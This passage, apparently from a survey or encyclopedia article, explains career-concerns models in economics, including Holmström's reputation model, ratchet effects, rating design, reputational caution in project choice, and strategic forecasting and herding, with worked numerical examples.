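Firms that can commit to future wages can reduce the delay. If workers could promise not to leave, a firm would do best to pay everything at the start, since money a worker has already received cannot discourage her from succeeding. Because workers can usually leave, the firm instead does best to hold money back for as long as possible. A skilled worker will probably have had her breakthrough by then, so late payments go mostly to unskilled workers, whose effort would have achieved nothing. With linear effort costs, the best contract includes a steady wage while the worker exerts full effort and a lump sum at the end if she never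 succeeds, much like severance pay.

### Higher expectations and new skills

In Holmström's model, a manager's reputation does not affect how hard it is in her interest to work, so she can exceed expectations without raising the effort that employers expect of her next year. This changes if pay rises more steeply at higher reputations, because well-regarded managers then work harder. If she exceeds expectations by one unit and employers raise their estimate of her ability by 0.5, they may also expect 0.1 more effort next time. They subtract that extra 0.1 from her next result before judging her ability, so she must work harder or lose some of the reputation she gained. Because she foresees this, she has less incentive to exceed expectations in the first place.

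Economists call this a ratchet effect. Cisternas (2018), in *Two-Sided Learning and the Ratchet Principle*, showed that learning alone can produce such an effect. In his model, a player and a market start with the same beliefs about a hidden state, such as ability, and both learn from a noisy public signal that the player can influence. He applied the result to career concerns, monetary policy and companies that manage their reported earnings.

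Workers have a different reason to hold back effort when the uncertainty is about the job rather than the worker. In V. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (2014), neither the employer nor the worker knows how difficult the job is. If the worker secretly shirks, the poor result leads her employer to think the job is hard and to offer better terms later. The employer must therefore offer steeper incentives to prevent shirking. But steep incentives can tempt her to overwork, since she can collect today's reward and quit if the employer then decides the job is easy.

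Effort can also make a person more able. In *Career Concerns and the Nature of Skills* (2018), Cisternas compared effort that raises output directly, which can be too high early in a career, with effort that matters only because it builds skill, in which workers always invest too little. The American Economic Association's *Why may workers underinvest in their skills?* (2018) illustrates the difference using a television contestant and an academic economist. The contestant can win a round through sheer effort and make the judges overestimate her talent. The economist has become better at writing papers, but her university credits part of her success to luck.

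Holmström's example with fixed ability shows the size of the problem. Suppose a manager secretly learns a skill before her first period that raises her output by one unit in every period of an endless career. Employers credit her with half of the improvement after one result, two thirds after two, and three quarters after three. At β = 0.9, the extra output is worth 10 in total, but her extra wages are worth only about 7.4 because employers recognize the improvement too slowly. A single burst of effort in the first period produces one unit of output once but raises her later wages by a total of 1.56, because employers keep giving her credit for it long after it has ended.

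Cisternas told the American Economic Association that most jobs combine the two cases. Underinvestment is a particular concern for freelancers, whose clients may know little of their past work, and he suggested that longer and better records would help. Longer records would make lasting skill easier to recognise, but as Holmström's model shows, they also give an established worker less reason to make an effort.

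### Designing a rating

Patients rarely see the results of all a surgeon's operations, but they may see a rating that a public agency calculates from those results. The agency could choose the formula to keep the surgeon working hard. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) worked out which formula produces the most effort. They extended Holmström's model by adding a rater who sees the worker's performance, commits to a formula, and shows employers only the rating.

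Their simplest example shows why full disclosure can fail to motivate effort. A rater has two measures, one of effort plus noise and the other of ability plus noise. If employers see both, they judge ability from the second alone, and the worker has no reason to make an effort. If the rater publishes only a blend of the two, employers cannot separate them, and extra effort raises their estimate of her ability. Suppose ability has a variance of 3, each noise has a variance of 1 and β is 0.9. Equal weights then produce an effort of 0.54, while a weight of two thirds on the effort measure produces the maximum of 0.675. A higher weight would make the rating respond more to effort, but employers would rely less on the rating when judging ability.

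The same logic applies to results from different dates. In one example, a career lasts three periods, β is 0.5, ability has a variance of 4, noise has a variance of 1, and employers in each period see only the current rating. The second-period rating is first-period output. The best third-period rating puts a weight of about −0.12 on first-period output and 1.12 on second-period output.

| | Effort in period 1 | Effort in period 2 | Total |
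|---|---|---|---|
| Employers see all past output | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Best linear rating | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

A good first period now raises the worker's rating in period 2 and lowers it in period 3. An impatient worker in period 1 cares little about what she will earn in period 3, so the third-period rating can do little to motivate her early on. But her first result still contains information about her ability. Subtracting a little of that result from the third-period rating removes some of the effect of ability while keeping nearly all of the effect of recent effort, which makes the rating more responsive to that effort. Hörner and Lambert call this benchmarking. In this three-period case, the negative weight appears only if the ratio of the variance of ability to the variance of noise exceeds (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 3 at β = 0.5 and 19 at β = 0.9.

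Both ratings in the example are linear, meaning they are weighted sums of past outputs. A rater could also publish letter grades, or flag only exceptional years. Hörner and Lambert proved that no such nonlinear rating produces more effort than the best linear one, provided time is continuous, all uncertainty is normally distributed and effort depends only on the date. They do not know whether this is also true in discrete time.

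Normality explains most of the result. A little extra effort raises employers' estimate, on average, by an amount that depends only on how the estimate covaries with past output. Any rating can be replaced by the part of it that is a weighted sum of past outputs. This part has the same covariance with past output and with ability as the full rating, but its variance is no higher and usually lower. Employers therefore respond at least as strongly to each point of it, so effort affects their estimate at least as much. The student whose talent was 0, 1 or 5 does not contradict this, because her talent was not normally distributed.

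When ability keeps drifting and the rating has settled into a steady pattern, the best weight on output of age τ has the form

A e^(−κτ) + B e^(−rτ)

The first term falls at rate κ, the rate at which old output becomes less relevant to present ability under Bayes' rule. It enters through the rater's own belief about the worker. The second falls at rate r, the worker's discount rate. Hörner and Lambert call the corresponding sum of past outputs the incentive state. This state lets good work affect the rating for a long time if the worker is patient, and makes the rating react quickly if she is impatient.

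Each of the two sums is a Markov process, meaning its present value contains everything in the past that helps predict its future. The rating as a whole usually lacks this property. Two surgeons with the same rating today may have different prospects, because one has a high belief and a low incentive state and the other has the reverse. In practice, a rater would keep two running totals for each surgeon and publish their sum.

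If the best linear rating would produce too much effort, the rater can reduce that effort by adding random noise to the rating. If the worker has several tasks, the best rating may encourage effort on a useless one when that is the only way to encourage useful work. The theory suits ratings of teachers or surgeons better than film reviews, which mainly help people choose. It also assumes that the rater sticks to the formula, even when negative weights require marking people down for past good performance.

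### When a bonus depends on what the market expects

Contracts do not create multiple equilibria in Gibbons and Murphy's additive model. Gan and Li studied what happens when effort makes performance more informative about ability. In their model, a project either succeeds or fails, and the employer pays a bonus for success. The worker then enters a labour market where employers have seen the outcome but not her effort.

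In their numerical example, half of all workers have high ability. A worker who shirks succeeds 10% of the time whatever her ability, while one who works succeeds 80% of the time if her ability is high and 40% if it is low. Working raises her chance of success by 50 percentage points on average. Working also costs her 0.5, so she works only if success is worth at least 1 more to her than failure. Her later pay equals the probability that the market assigns to her having high ability.

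If the market expects her to work, it puts that probability at 2/3 after a success and 1/4 after a failure. Success is then worth 5/12 to her career, and a bonus of 7/12 is just enough to make her willing to work. But if the market expects her to shirk, it learns nothing about her ability from the outcome, so success does nothing for her career. The same bonus is then too small, and she shirks, as the market expected. An employer who has cut the bonus to the minimum therefore risks her shirking if the market's expectations change.

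A bonus slightly above 1 for everyone would rule out shirking, since each worker would work whatever the market expected. Gan and Li showed that an employer with many similar workers can achieve the same result for less by paying them different bonuses. Suppose half of them receive slightly more than 1. They will certainly work, and a market that knows the firm's pay policy has to expect this. Even if the market expects the other half to shirk, success is worth at least 0.22 to any worker's career. The other half will therefore work for slightly more than 0.78, which brings the average bonus down to about 0.89.

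Repeating this step with more bonus levels each time leads to the cheapest policy, which spreads bonuses continuously from 7/12 to 1. In the example, the average bonus is about 0.78. This is about 0.20 more than the 0.58 that would be enough if the market were sure to expect effort, and about 0.22 less than giving everyone a bonus of 1.

The saving requires individual bonuses to be secret. The market must know the distribution of bonuses but not what each worker was offered, or it would expect workers with low bonuses to shirk and judge their results accordingly. If every offer were public, the employer would have to pay each worker the full bonus of 1. Gan and Li therefore predict that bans on asking applicants about past pay could widen differences among otherwise identical workers, even if they narrow the gaps between men and women or between racial groups. They also predict wider differences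 where workers care more about their future careers.

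## Why decisions that reveal ability make people cautious

In the second half of his article, Holmström argued that career concerns distort a manager's choice of projects. Earlier theories had attributed managers' caution to pay tied to profits, which exposes them to some of the firm's risk. A large firm could solve that problem by paying a manager a fixed salary and asking her to act in its interest. But Holmström pointed out that a firm cannot keep her salary fixed for a whole career, because rivals will bid for her if her projects succeed, so each project tests her talent.

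### A fair gamble on reputation

In Holmström's first example, a manager looks through a set of possible projects that only she can see and proposes at most one. Her superiors can check everything about the project she proposes, but nothing about the others. Nobody, including her, knows whether she is talented.

Suppose she has the share-picker's odds from earlier, with a 0.5 probability of being talented and a success rate of 80% if she is and 60% if she is not. A success would raise her reputation to 0.57 and a failure would lower it to 0.33. If her future pay is proportional to her reputation, every project is a fair gamble. A manager who is indifferent to risk might as well propose the project that is best for the firm. But if she dislikes risk even slightly, she would rather propose nothing and keep her reputation at 0.50. She can claim that she found no worthwhile project, and nobody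 can prove her wrong.

She and the firm care about different risks. Another project might have the same profits and the same 70% overall chance of success, but succeed 95% of the time under a talented manager and 45% under an untalented one. A success would raise her reputation to 0.68 and a failure would lower it to 0.08. Unless the firm wants to learn about her ability, it has no reason to prefer either project, but she prefers the one that reveals less. She may even be happy to gamble with the firm's money if everyone would blame a failure on bad luck.

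Holmström concluded that the manager needs some stake in the profits. He suggested that stock options might work better than shares because they have no downside, but he left the question for later analysis.

### When only the manager sees the odds

In his second example, even a manager who is indifferent to risk turns down good projects. The only project earns 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. An untalented manager succeeds half the time. A talented one succeeds with probability s, which the manager sees but cannot prove to anyone. Employers know only that s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager doesn't know whether she is talented, and the probability that she is talented is 0.5, so her own chance of success is halfway between s and 0.5. The efficient rule is to invest whenever s exceeds 0.5, because the project is then profitable on average.

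Suppose employers believe she follows this rule. The average s among managers who invest is 0.75, so employers expect talented investors to succeed 75% of the time and untalented ones 50%. A success raises her reputation to 0.60 and a failure lowers it to 0.33. To keep her expected reputation at 0.50, she needs a 62.5% chance of success, which requires an s of 0.75. She therefore turns down every project with an s between 0.5 and 0.75, even though each is profitable on average.

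The break-even s of 0.75 is also the average s of the managers whom employers expect to invest. This is because, by Bayes' rule, investing leaves reputation unchanged on average across those managers. A manager with an average project therefore breaks even, and one with a below-average project expects to lose reputation.

Once employers realise that she invests only above 0.75, they expect even more of those who invest, and the break-even point rises again:

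| Employers expect investment above | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | She invests only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.938 |
| 0.938 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.969 |

Each round halves the remaining distance to 1. Never investing is the only rule she would follow if employers expected her to follow it. Holmström compared this to George Akerlof's "lemons" model, in which the market for used cars can collapse because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones.

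The collapse is complete only because she cares solely about her reputation. If she also received a share of the profits, she would still back the most promising projects. The problem would disappear if she could prove s to her superiors, because employers would then judge her result against the project's true odds. Holmström thought this might help explain why firms have such detailed and centralised investment procedures, which may be used to evaluate managers as much as to choose projects.

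### Seeing the decision or only its result

In Holmström's model, employers see both whether the manager invested and how the project turned out. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asked whether an employer or client is better off seeing only the result. Mutual fund investors, for example, see the fund's yearly return but only occasional snapshots of its holdings.

His main example can be told with fund managers. Half are good and half are bad, and nobody knows who is which. Half of all companies are about to boom and half are about to slump. Good managers always recognise a coming boom but can only guess when a slump is coming, and bad managers always guess. Each manager forms a private impression of a company and either buys its shares or stays out. If they all follow their impressions, good managers are right 75% of the time and bad ones 50%, for an average of 62.5%.

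Suppose investors see only whether the manager was right. His reputation rises from 1/2 to 3/5 if he was right and falls to 1/3 if he was wrong. (The March 2005 version gives 2/5 instead of 1/3, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule but does not affect the argument.) His best policy is to be right as often as possible, so he follows his impression.

Now suppose investors also see whether he bought. If the company slumps, his reputation stays at 1/2 whatever he did, because good and bad managers were both guessing. If it booms, buying raises his reputation to 2/3, while staying out lowers it to zero, because a good manager would have seen the boom coming. Buying can only help his reputation, so he buys even when he expects a slump. Everyone's decisions are then right only half the time, and investors learn nothing about which managers are good.

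Prat calls this conformity, because managers do what people expect an able manager to do. In this example that means buying, so being watched makes them bolder. In another profession, people might associate ability with the cautious choice.

Letting investors see the decision is harmful only if one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good managers could also recognise some slumps, staying out would sometimes be a sign of skill too. In the example, if good managers mistake no more than a quarter of slumps for booms, managers follow their impressions even when investors are watching. Investors then benefit from seeing the decisions, because they learn more about ability and the decisions are no worse.

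Once a manager has made a decision in good faith, investors always want to see it. They would learn the most from it in the cases where managers who expected to be watched would have ignored their own information. To get good decisions in those cases, investors have to commit in advance not to look at what the manager decides.

Managers have less reason to conform when others can see the results, since a manager who ignores his own information is more likely to be wrong. Prat showed that the more likely people are to see results, the more openly they can observe decisions without causing conformity. He inferred that institutions should not disclose decisions before the results are visible, and noted that more than thirty countries with open-government codes allow some secrecy while officials are deliberating.

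He also cited a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Companies that sponsor pension funds discuss strategy with the fund managers, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence. Changes in what central banks publish, covered in a later section, offer a closer test.

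Letting the people who judge an expert see the results of her decisions can also do harm. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that it can make her more likely to choose the option with the best chance of being correct, which is not always the best choice when some mistakes are worse than others. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of cancer will probably be right if she says there is none, but ordering a test may be much better for the patient.

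### How much confidence a risky recommendation needs

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* gives a formula for how confident an expert must be before she recommends a risky option. The safe option reveals nothing about her. If she recommends the risky one, the organisation carries it out with probability λ, and everyone then sees whether it succeeds. Let p be her estimate of its chance of success, Δ_s what a success adds to the value of her career, Δ_f what a failure adds (a negative number), and b a bonus for success. Compared with the safe option, recommending the risky one is worth

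λ × [p(Δ_s + b) + (1 − p)Δ_f]

She breaks even when the bracket is zero, so she recommends the risky option only if p is at least

p̄ = −Δ_f / (Δ_s + b − Δ_f)

If a success adds 0.1, a failure subtracts 0.3, and there is no bonus, p̄ is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. A bonus of 0.2 lowers p̄ to 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

λ does not appear in the formula for p̄. Extra layers of approval therefore reduce how many risky projects the organisation tries, but not how many the expert recommends. Doubling both the gain and the loss would not change p̄ either if there were no bonus. With the bonus of 0.2, it would raise p̄ from 0.5 to 0.6, because the bonus would now be small compared with what she has at stake in her career.

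The formula treats the gain and the loss as fixed, but both depend on employers' beliefs about how selective she is. Holmström's second example starts with a gain of 0.10 and a loss of 0.167, for which the formula gives his cutoff of 62.5%. The gain and loss then change as employers adjust their beliefs, and the cutoff keeps rising until nobody invests.

Does caution increase with reputation? According to the article, the cutoff rises if

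p̄Δ_s′ + (1 − p̄)Δ_f′ ≤ 0

where Δ_s′ and Δ_f′ are the rates at which the two career effects change as reputation rises. In other words, failure must become more damaging relative to what success offers. Suppose again that able experts succeed 80% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that career value equals reputation. At a reputation of 0.5, a success adds 0.071 and a failure costs 0.167, so the cutoff is 0.70. At a reputation of 0.9, a success adds only 0.023, since employers expected it, while a failure costs 0.082, and the cutoff is 0.78.

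A higher cutoff does not necessarily mean fewer risky recommendations, though, because an expert with a better reputation also has more reason to expect success. With no other information about a project, she would estimate its chance of success at 0.70 if her reputation were 0.5 and at 0.78 if it were 0.9, and she would break even in both cases. This is consistent with *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025), which finds that career concerns do not make people with high reputations more cautious if the safe option reveals nothing, successes and failures are equally visible, and career value is a linear or convex function of reputation.

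The article's own arguments for its condition are weak. One is that organisations follow eminent experts' advice more often, which makes their failures more visible, but λ has no effect on the cutoff. Lukyanov even finds that making failures more visible can reduce caution among people with high reputations, if the visibility of successes rises less or not at all. An appendix to the article derives the condition from normally distributed signals, but the derivation contains a sign error. It implies that experts with higher reputations before a failure have lower reputations after it, whereas Bayes' rule implies that they have higher ones. In the example above, the expert who started at 0.5 falls to 0.33, and the one who started at 0.9 falls to 0.82.

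If the condition fails, people with better reputations need less confidence to recommend a risk. Suppose one more success would bring a star surgeon the top post in her field, so she would gain 0.3 from a success and lose 0.3 from a failure. Her cutoff is 0.5, compared with 0.75 for a junior colleague who would gain only 0.1 from a success and lose 0.3 from a failure.

### When career concerns make people bold

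Holmström listed reasons why managers might be less cautious than in his examples. One is that pay may rise more steeply at higher reputations. If an attractive job goes only to people with reputations above 0.55, a manager at 0.50 has no chance of getting it by playing it safe. She may propose a project that has a 70% chance of raising her reputation to 0.57, even if it is likely to lose money for the firm.

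Managers may also know more about their own ability than employers do. In *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, Chen (2015) studied a manager's choice between a safe project and a risky one. The risky project's success depends on her ability and on the project's quality, which only she sees. If she knows no more about her ability than the market does, she invests too little in the risky project, as in Holmström's second example. If she privately knows her ability, she always invests too much, whatever the shape of her rewards.

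The reversal happens because playing safe becomes a sign of low ability. Suppose half of all managers are able, and that able managers choose the risky project 60% of the time and the others 40%. A manager who plays safe then sees her reputation, the probability that she is able, fall from 0.50 to 0.40. If the risky project fails for 30% of the able managers who choose it and for 40% of the others, a manager who chooses it and fails has a reputation of 0.53. Chen proves that failing at the risky project leaves a manager with a better reputation than playing safe, under a standard condition on how success rates differ between able and less able managers. The result applies to lawyers who can settle a case or go to trial, and to doctors who can prescribe a drug or operate.

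Managers who privately know their own ability can still be too cautious. In *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation* (Caruana and Celentani, 2002), good managers can tell exactly which projects will succeed, while bad managers cannot tell at all and know that they are bad. Projects are profitable on average, so a bad manager should invest. But good managers never back a project that fails, so a failure would reveal that he is bad, while turning the project down might make him look as if he had foreseen a failure. Caruana and Celentani found that managers invest too much when their initial reputation is low, too little when it is intermediate, and efficiently when it is high.

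Caution can also increase over a career. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Able people have better information, so they respond to it more strongly. If everyone expects an investment of 100, an able manager with good news might invest 130 and a less able one 110. A manager who wants to look able will therefore exaggerate his response at first. Later, a large change of plan would suggest that his early information was poor, so he keeps to his plan even when new information counts against it. Neither result depends on the shape of rewards. The later reluctance to change plans might weaken, however, if able people's information also improved faster, since a change of mind could then be a sign of ability.

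The same reluctance can make managers slow to stop failing projects, which an outsider might mistake for a willingness to take risks. Halac and Kremer, in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, found that managers who learn privately that a project is going badly delay stopping it because stopping would amount to admitting failure.

### Paying people after a failure

Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, argue that when career concerns make advisers too cautious, paying them when the projects they recommend fail is a cheaper remedy than a bonus for success.

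In the formula example, a success gained the adviser 0.1 and a failure lost her 0.3, so she had to be 75% confident to recommend a project. A bonus of 0.2 for success lowered the cutoff to 50%. A payment of 0.2 after failure would do the same by reducing her loss to 0.1, the same size as her gain. But paying for failure would cost the organisation less, because advisers would recommend every project above the 50% cutoff, and most of these would succeed. If 70% did, success bonuses for 100 recommended projects would cost 70 × 0.2 = 14, and failure payments would cost 30 × 0.2 = 6. Most of the success bonuses would go to confident advisers who would have recommended their projects anyway.

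Lukyanov and colleagues prove the general result in a model where nobody knows the adviser's ability in advance and she has a small stake in each project. Let c be the confidence cutoff the organisation wants, and D the extra encouragement an adviser with confidence c needs. The cheapest contract pays D/(1 − c) after a failure and nothing extra otherwise. In the article's numerical example, this contract costs about 39% less than a bonus for success. The result does not require advisers to dislike risk.

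Compensating the adviser for failure gives her little reason to recommend bad projects, because the payments are small and the model assumes that her stake is large enough for success to remain better for her than playing safe. In the example, she loses 0.4 when a project fails and receives only about 0.028 in compensation. Instead of cash, the compensation could be a guarantee that she keeps her job, or an evaluation based on whether her advice was reasonable when she gave it.

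The organisation should never remove all of the excess caution. In the example, the efficient cutoff is 0.500, advisers left alone use 0.525, and the best cutoff, counting the cost of payments, is 0.508. A project at the efficient cutoff only breaks even, so the organisation loses almost nothing by letting advisers reject it, and it saves money on payments. If rules cap what the organisation may pay after a failure, it should pay up to the cap first and use success bonuses only for the rest. If rules forbid payments after a failure, it may do best to accept the caution.

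Keeping vetoes secret can also encourage an adviser to recommend risky projects. Suppose an internal reviewer catches some bad projects before launch. If outsiders learn about a veto, it damages the adviser's reputation as much as a failure would, but she has less to fear from recommending a risk if they cannot distinguish a veto from safe advice. Secrecy has this advantage only while she still needs encouragement. In the example, she no longer needs any once the reviewer catches about 5% of bad projects if vetoes are secret, or about 7% if they are public.

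The cost comparison assumes that the adviser's base salary is fixed. If the organisation could cut her salary by the expected value of any extra payments, both kinds of bonus might cost the same overall. In Caruana and Celentani's earlier model, where managers know their own ability, generous pay after poor results corrected managers' decisions, but only partly. They offered such pay as a possible explanation for golden parachutes. In Chen's model, by contrast, people who know their own ability already take too many risks, and paying them after failures would encourage them to take more.

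## Reporting to look well informed

A manager who avoids a risky project hides how it would have turned out, but anyone can check a forecaster's prediction against the outcome. Even so, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in their model of reputational cheap talk that a forecaster who wants a reputation for accuracy usually shouldn't just say what she knows.

### When the expected answer is safer

The share-pickers from the first example fit the simplest version of the model. Each expert gets a private signal that a share will rise or fall, and the signal is right with probability (1 + t)/2, where t is her ability. Setting t to 0.6 for the better kind and 0.2 for the weaker kind gives the same success rates as before, 80% and 60%. The average t is 0.4, so an expert who does not know which kind she is expects her signal to be right 70% of the time.

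If the client takes her at her word, her reputation again moves to 0.57 after a correct call and 0.33 after a wrong one. She therefore predicts whichever outcome she thinks is more likely, even if her signal points to the other. For example, if everyone initially gives each of 100 shares an 80% chance of rising, she gets a false "fall" signal for 24 of the 80 that will rise and a true one for 14 of the 20 that will fall. A share with a "fall" signal therefore still has a 24/38, or 63%, chance of rising. She says "rise" because that gives her an expected reputation of 0.48, compared with 0.42 for saying "fall".

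Truthful reporting is an equilibrium only if the prior, the initial probability of a rise, lies between (1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2, where t is now average ability. In the example, these bounds are 0.3 and 0.7. If the prior is 0.7 and she gets a signal of a fall, she thinks a rise and a fall are equally likely. At any higher prior, she hides that signal.

At a prior of 0.8, every expert says "rise", so a client who understands this learns nothing from the report, and the expert's reputation stays at 0.50. Whether the withheld information matters depends on the client's decision. A client who buys any share with a better than even chance of rising would have bought this one anyway, but one who needs a 70% chance would have wanted to know that the expert's private information had lowered it to 63%.

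Inside the range, experts can be truthful, but babbling is also an equilibrium. At a prior of 0.6 there is another in which experts who receive a signal of a fall report it only two thirds of the time. Higher average ability widens the range. If t were 0.8, experts could be truthful at any prior between 0.1 and 0.9. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023) tested the model in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls* and found that people did report more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

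### Why finer signals make truth harder

An expert with a yes-or-no signal can only report it or reverse it, and inside the range, reporting it is clearly better for the expert than reversing it. But most real information comes in degrees. An economist who privately expects growth of 3.1% can announce 3.0%, and such a small change is much more tempting than a reversal.

Let V(m|s) be her expected payoff from reporting m when her signal is s and the evaluator believes her. For the truth to be her best report, a tiny change in m must neither raise nor lower her payoff when m equals s. This has to hold at every signal she might receive:

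V_m(s|s) = 0 for all s

where V_m is the derivative with respect to the report. Her payoff is an average over the possible states of the world, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The condition might happen to hold for one particular prior, because a gain in some states exactly cancels a loss in others. A slightly different prior changes the weights and upsets the balance. The condition can survive every such change only if shading the report makes no difference in any state. But then comparing reports with outcomes would tell the evaluator nothing about ability, and no reputation would be at stake.

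Ottaviani and Sørensen prove an impossibility result: under mild smoothness conditions, truthful reporting is not an equilibrium for an "open and dense" set of priors and payoff functions. If truthful reporting is an equilibrium for some prior and payoff function, an arbitrarily small change to them can destroy it. If it isn't an equilibrium, small enough changes will not make it one.

They found two cases in which experts tell the truth. In one, the signal is either exactly right or pure noise, so no number other than the signal has any chance of being exactly right. In the other, nobody has any prior idea of the answer, as when guessing where a spinning wheel will stop. The second case suggests that prior beliefs cause the misreporting, since without them there is no expected answer to shade towards.

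### Which way the forecast moves

In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyzed the temptation to misreport in order to look well informed, for forecasters whose information is normally distributed. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and one forecaster has a private signal of 4%. If this prior and her signal are equally precise, her honest forecast is 3%, halfway between them.

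A market that expects honesty will infer from a forecast of 3% that her signal was 4%. When it sees actual growth, it will judge her by how close her *signal* was, since able forecasters have more accurate signals. But she expects growth of 3%, so she wants the market to think her signal was 3%. An honest forecaster with that signal would announce 2.5%, so she does too. In general, if the honest forecast gives the signal a weight of w, the tempting one gives it a weight of w².

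Once the market expects every forecaster to shade by this rule, it will read 2.5% as a signal of 4%, and she will want to shade further. So no rule that lets the market recover her signal can be an equilibrium. In equilibrium she can report more vaguely, saying only whether her signal was above or below 2%. If the prior and the signal's error each have a variance of 1, a reader's best forecast is 2.56% after "above" and 1.44% after "below", so forecasters with signals of 4% and 2.2% both in effect announce 2.56%.

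Equilibrium forecasts are therefore neither too timid nor too bold on average, but they contain less information than honest ones. In this example, a reader with no forecast has a mean squared error of 1.00. An honest forecast would cut it to 0.50, but the two-message forecast cuts it only to 0.68.

The market could get honest forecasts by committing in advance to grade forecasters only on the distance between forecast and outcome, because an honest forecast minimises that distance on average. But the commitment is hard to keep. If a forecaster honestly forecasts 3%, the market can infer that her signal was 4%, and the signal is better evidence of her ability than the forecast is.

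### Direction without intensity

How much can an expert convey if she is free to use any words she likes? Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, answered this for one convenient family of signals. The signal s lies between −1 and 1, its sign gives the direction and its size gives the strength. In the simplest case the state x is either 1 ("up") or −1 ("down"), with equal probability. The evaluator reads any message as the average signal, m, of the experts who send it. After seeing the state, the evaluator changes the estimate of her ability by

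Var(t) × mx / (1 + mxT)

where T is average ability and Var(t) is its variance. A strong message in the right direction earns the most, and a strong message in the wrong direction costs the most. Averaging over the two states, an expert with signal s expects a change of

Var(t) × T × m(s − m) / (1 − m²T²)

For an expert whose signal points up, this is positive only if m lies between 0 and s. If the evaluator thought her signal was stronger than it is, her expected reputation would fall. When T is 0.4, she would most like the evaluator to think her signal is about half as strong as it is.

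Suppose experts try to use two "up" messages, a mild one for signals between 0 and 0.5 and a strong one for signals between 0.5 and 1. An expert at the border, with a signal of 0.5, would have to be indifferent between them. But she expects to gain from the mild message, because the average signal behind it, 0.25, is below her own, and to lose from the strong one, because its average, 0.75, is above her own. So she strictly prefers the mild message, as do experts with somewhat stronger signals. Moving the border does not make the expert there indifferent, because the border always lies between the two averages. An equilibrium can therefore have at most one "up" message and one "down" message. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this limit of two messages holds for any prior in this family.

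An expert may be unable to convey anything even with only two messages. If average ability is 0.5 and the signal is a yes or no, she can report truthfully at any prior between 0.25 and 0.75. If signals vary in strength, the same expert can convey something only if the prior is between 0.493 and 0.507. When the prior favours "up", an expert with a faint signal also leans towards "up". For her to be indifferent between the two messages, "up" has to be the riskier claim, which only experts with fairly strong signals make. This can offset only a very small tilt in the prior.

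Those figures are not a general rule. In the normal model, the two-message equilibrium always exists. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found a slightly different signal structure that has an equilibrium with three messages. More generally, experts lose the ability to say how strong their evidence is before they lose the ability to say which way it points.

### Experts who know how good they are

So far, the expert has known no more about her ability than the client does. If she does know her ability, she can show confidence by giving a contrary opinion.

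In the earlier example of a share with an 80% chance of rising, experts who did not know their ability all said "rise". If experts do know their ability, a better expert who gets a signal to fall thinks the chances are even, while a weaker expert with the same signal still gives a rise a 73% chance. If only better experts said "fall", saying it would prove ability whatever the share did next, so weaker experts would copy them. In the most informative equilibrium, better experts always report a signal to fall, and weaker experts report it about 76% of the time. The client now learns something, although part of this information comes from weaker experts who say "fall" while believing that a rise is more likely.

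With finer signals, the temptation can reverse. Able forecasters rely more on their own information, so their honest forecasts are more spread out. Ottaviani and Sørensen show, in an example with normal distributions, that an expert who knows her ability wants to exaggerate if the market expects honest forecasts. In equilibrium, the market allows for this, so experts can't systematically mislead it.

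This suggests that forecasters should become bolder as they learn how good they are. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that Prendergast and Stole predicted the opposite. In Prendergast and Stole's model, however, the market never sees the true state, so the two predictions need not apply to the same careers.

### Competing for a single prize

Caring about relative reputation does not by itself push forecasters apart. Suppose an expert is paid according to her own ability and her rivals', and their signals are independent once the outcome is known. Her report can't change what the evaluator will think of her rivals, only what he will think of her, so she reports exactly as she would if she were alone.

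Incentives are different in a contest with one prize, such as a newspaper competition in which the forecaster closest to the outcome wins and coming second is worth little. If everyone else reports honestly, their forecasts cluster around the prior of 2%. A forecaster with a signal of 4% is most likely to be exactly right if she says 3%, but many others will be right with her if growth is close to 2%, and fewer if it is higher. Forecasting slightly above 3% barely reduces her chance of being right, and she would share the prize with fewer people if she won.

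With very many forecasters, Ottaviani and Sørensen find an equilibrium in which the weight on the private signal is

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

where τ is the precision of the signal and ν is the precision of the prior. When the two are equal, C is 0.62 instead of the honest 0.50, and she announces 3.24%. A reader who takes the forecast at face value has a mean squared error of 0.53. But every signal leads to a different forecast, so a reader who knows the rule can work back to the signal of 4% and recover the full 0.50. The contest produces exaggerated forecasts that lose no information, while the concern for reputation produced unbiased ones that did.

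The two theories also predict different patterns in data. Honest forecasts and forecasts in the reputational equilibrium are uncorrelated with their own errors, while contest forecasts tend to be too high when they are high and too low when they are low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies by Eric Zitzewitz and by Dan Bernhardt and colleagues that found this second pattern, which favours the contest theory. But an analyst may have both motives, and Marinovic et al. (2013) later combined reputation, contests and bias in one model that economists can estimate from data.

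### Following the first speaker

Experts often speak after hearing someone else. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models a manager who decides whether to invest and a second who sees that decision before making her own. Smart managers receive useful signals and the others receive noise, but nobody knows who is smart. The second manager may ignore her own signal and copy the first because she wants to look smart.

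Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would herd only if smart managers' signals were correlated rather than independent, so that they tended to make the same mistakes. Two managers who disagree are then less likely to be smart, while a manager who is wrong along with others can share the blame.

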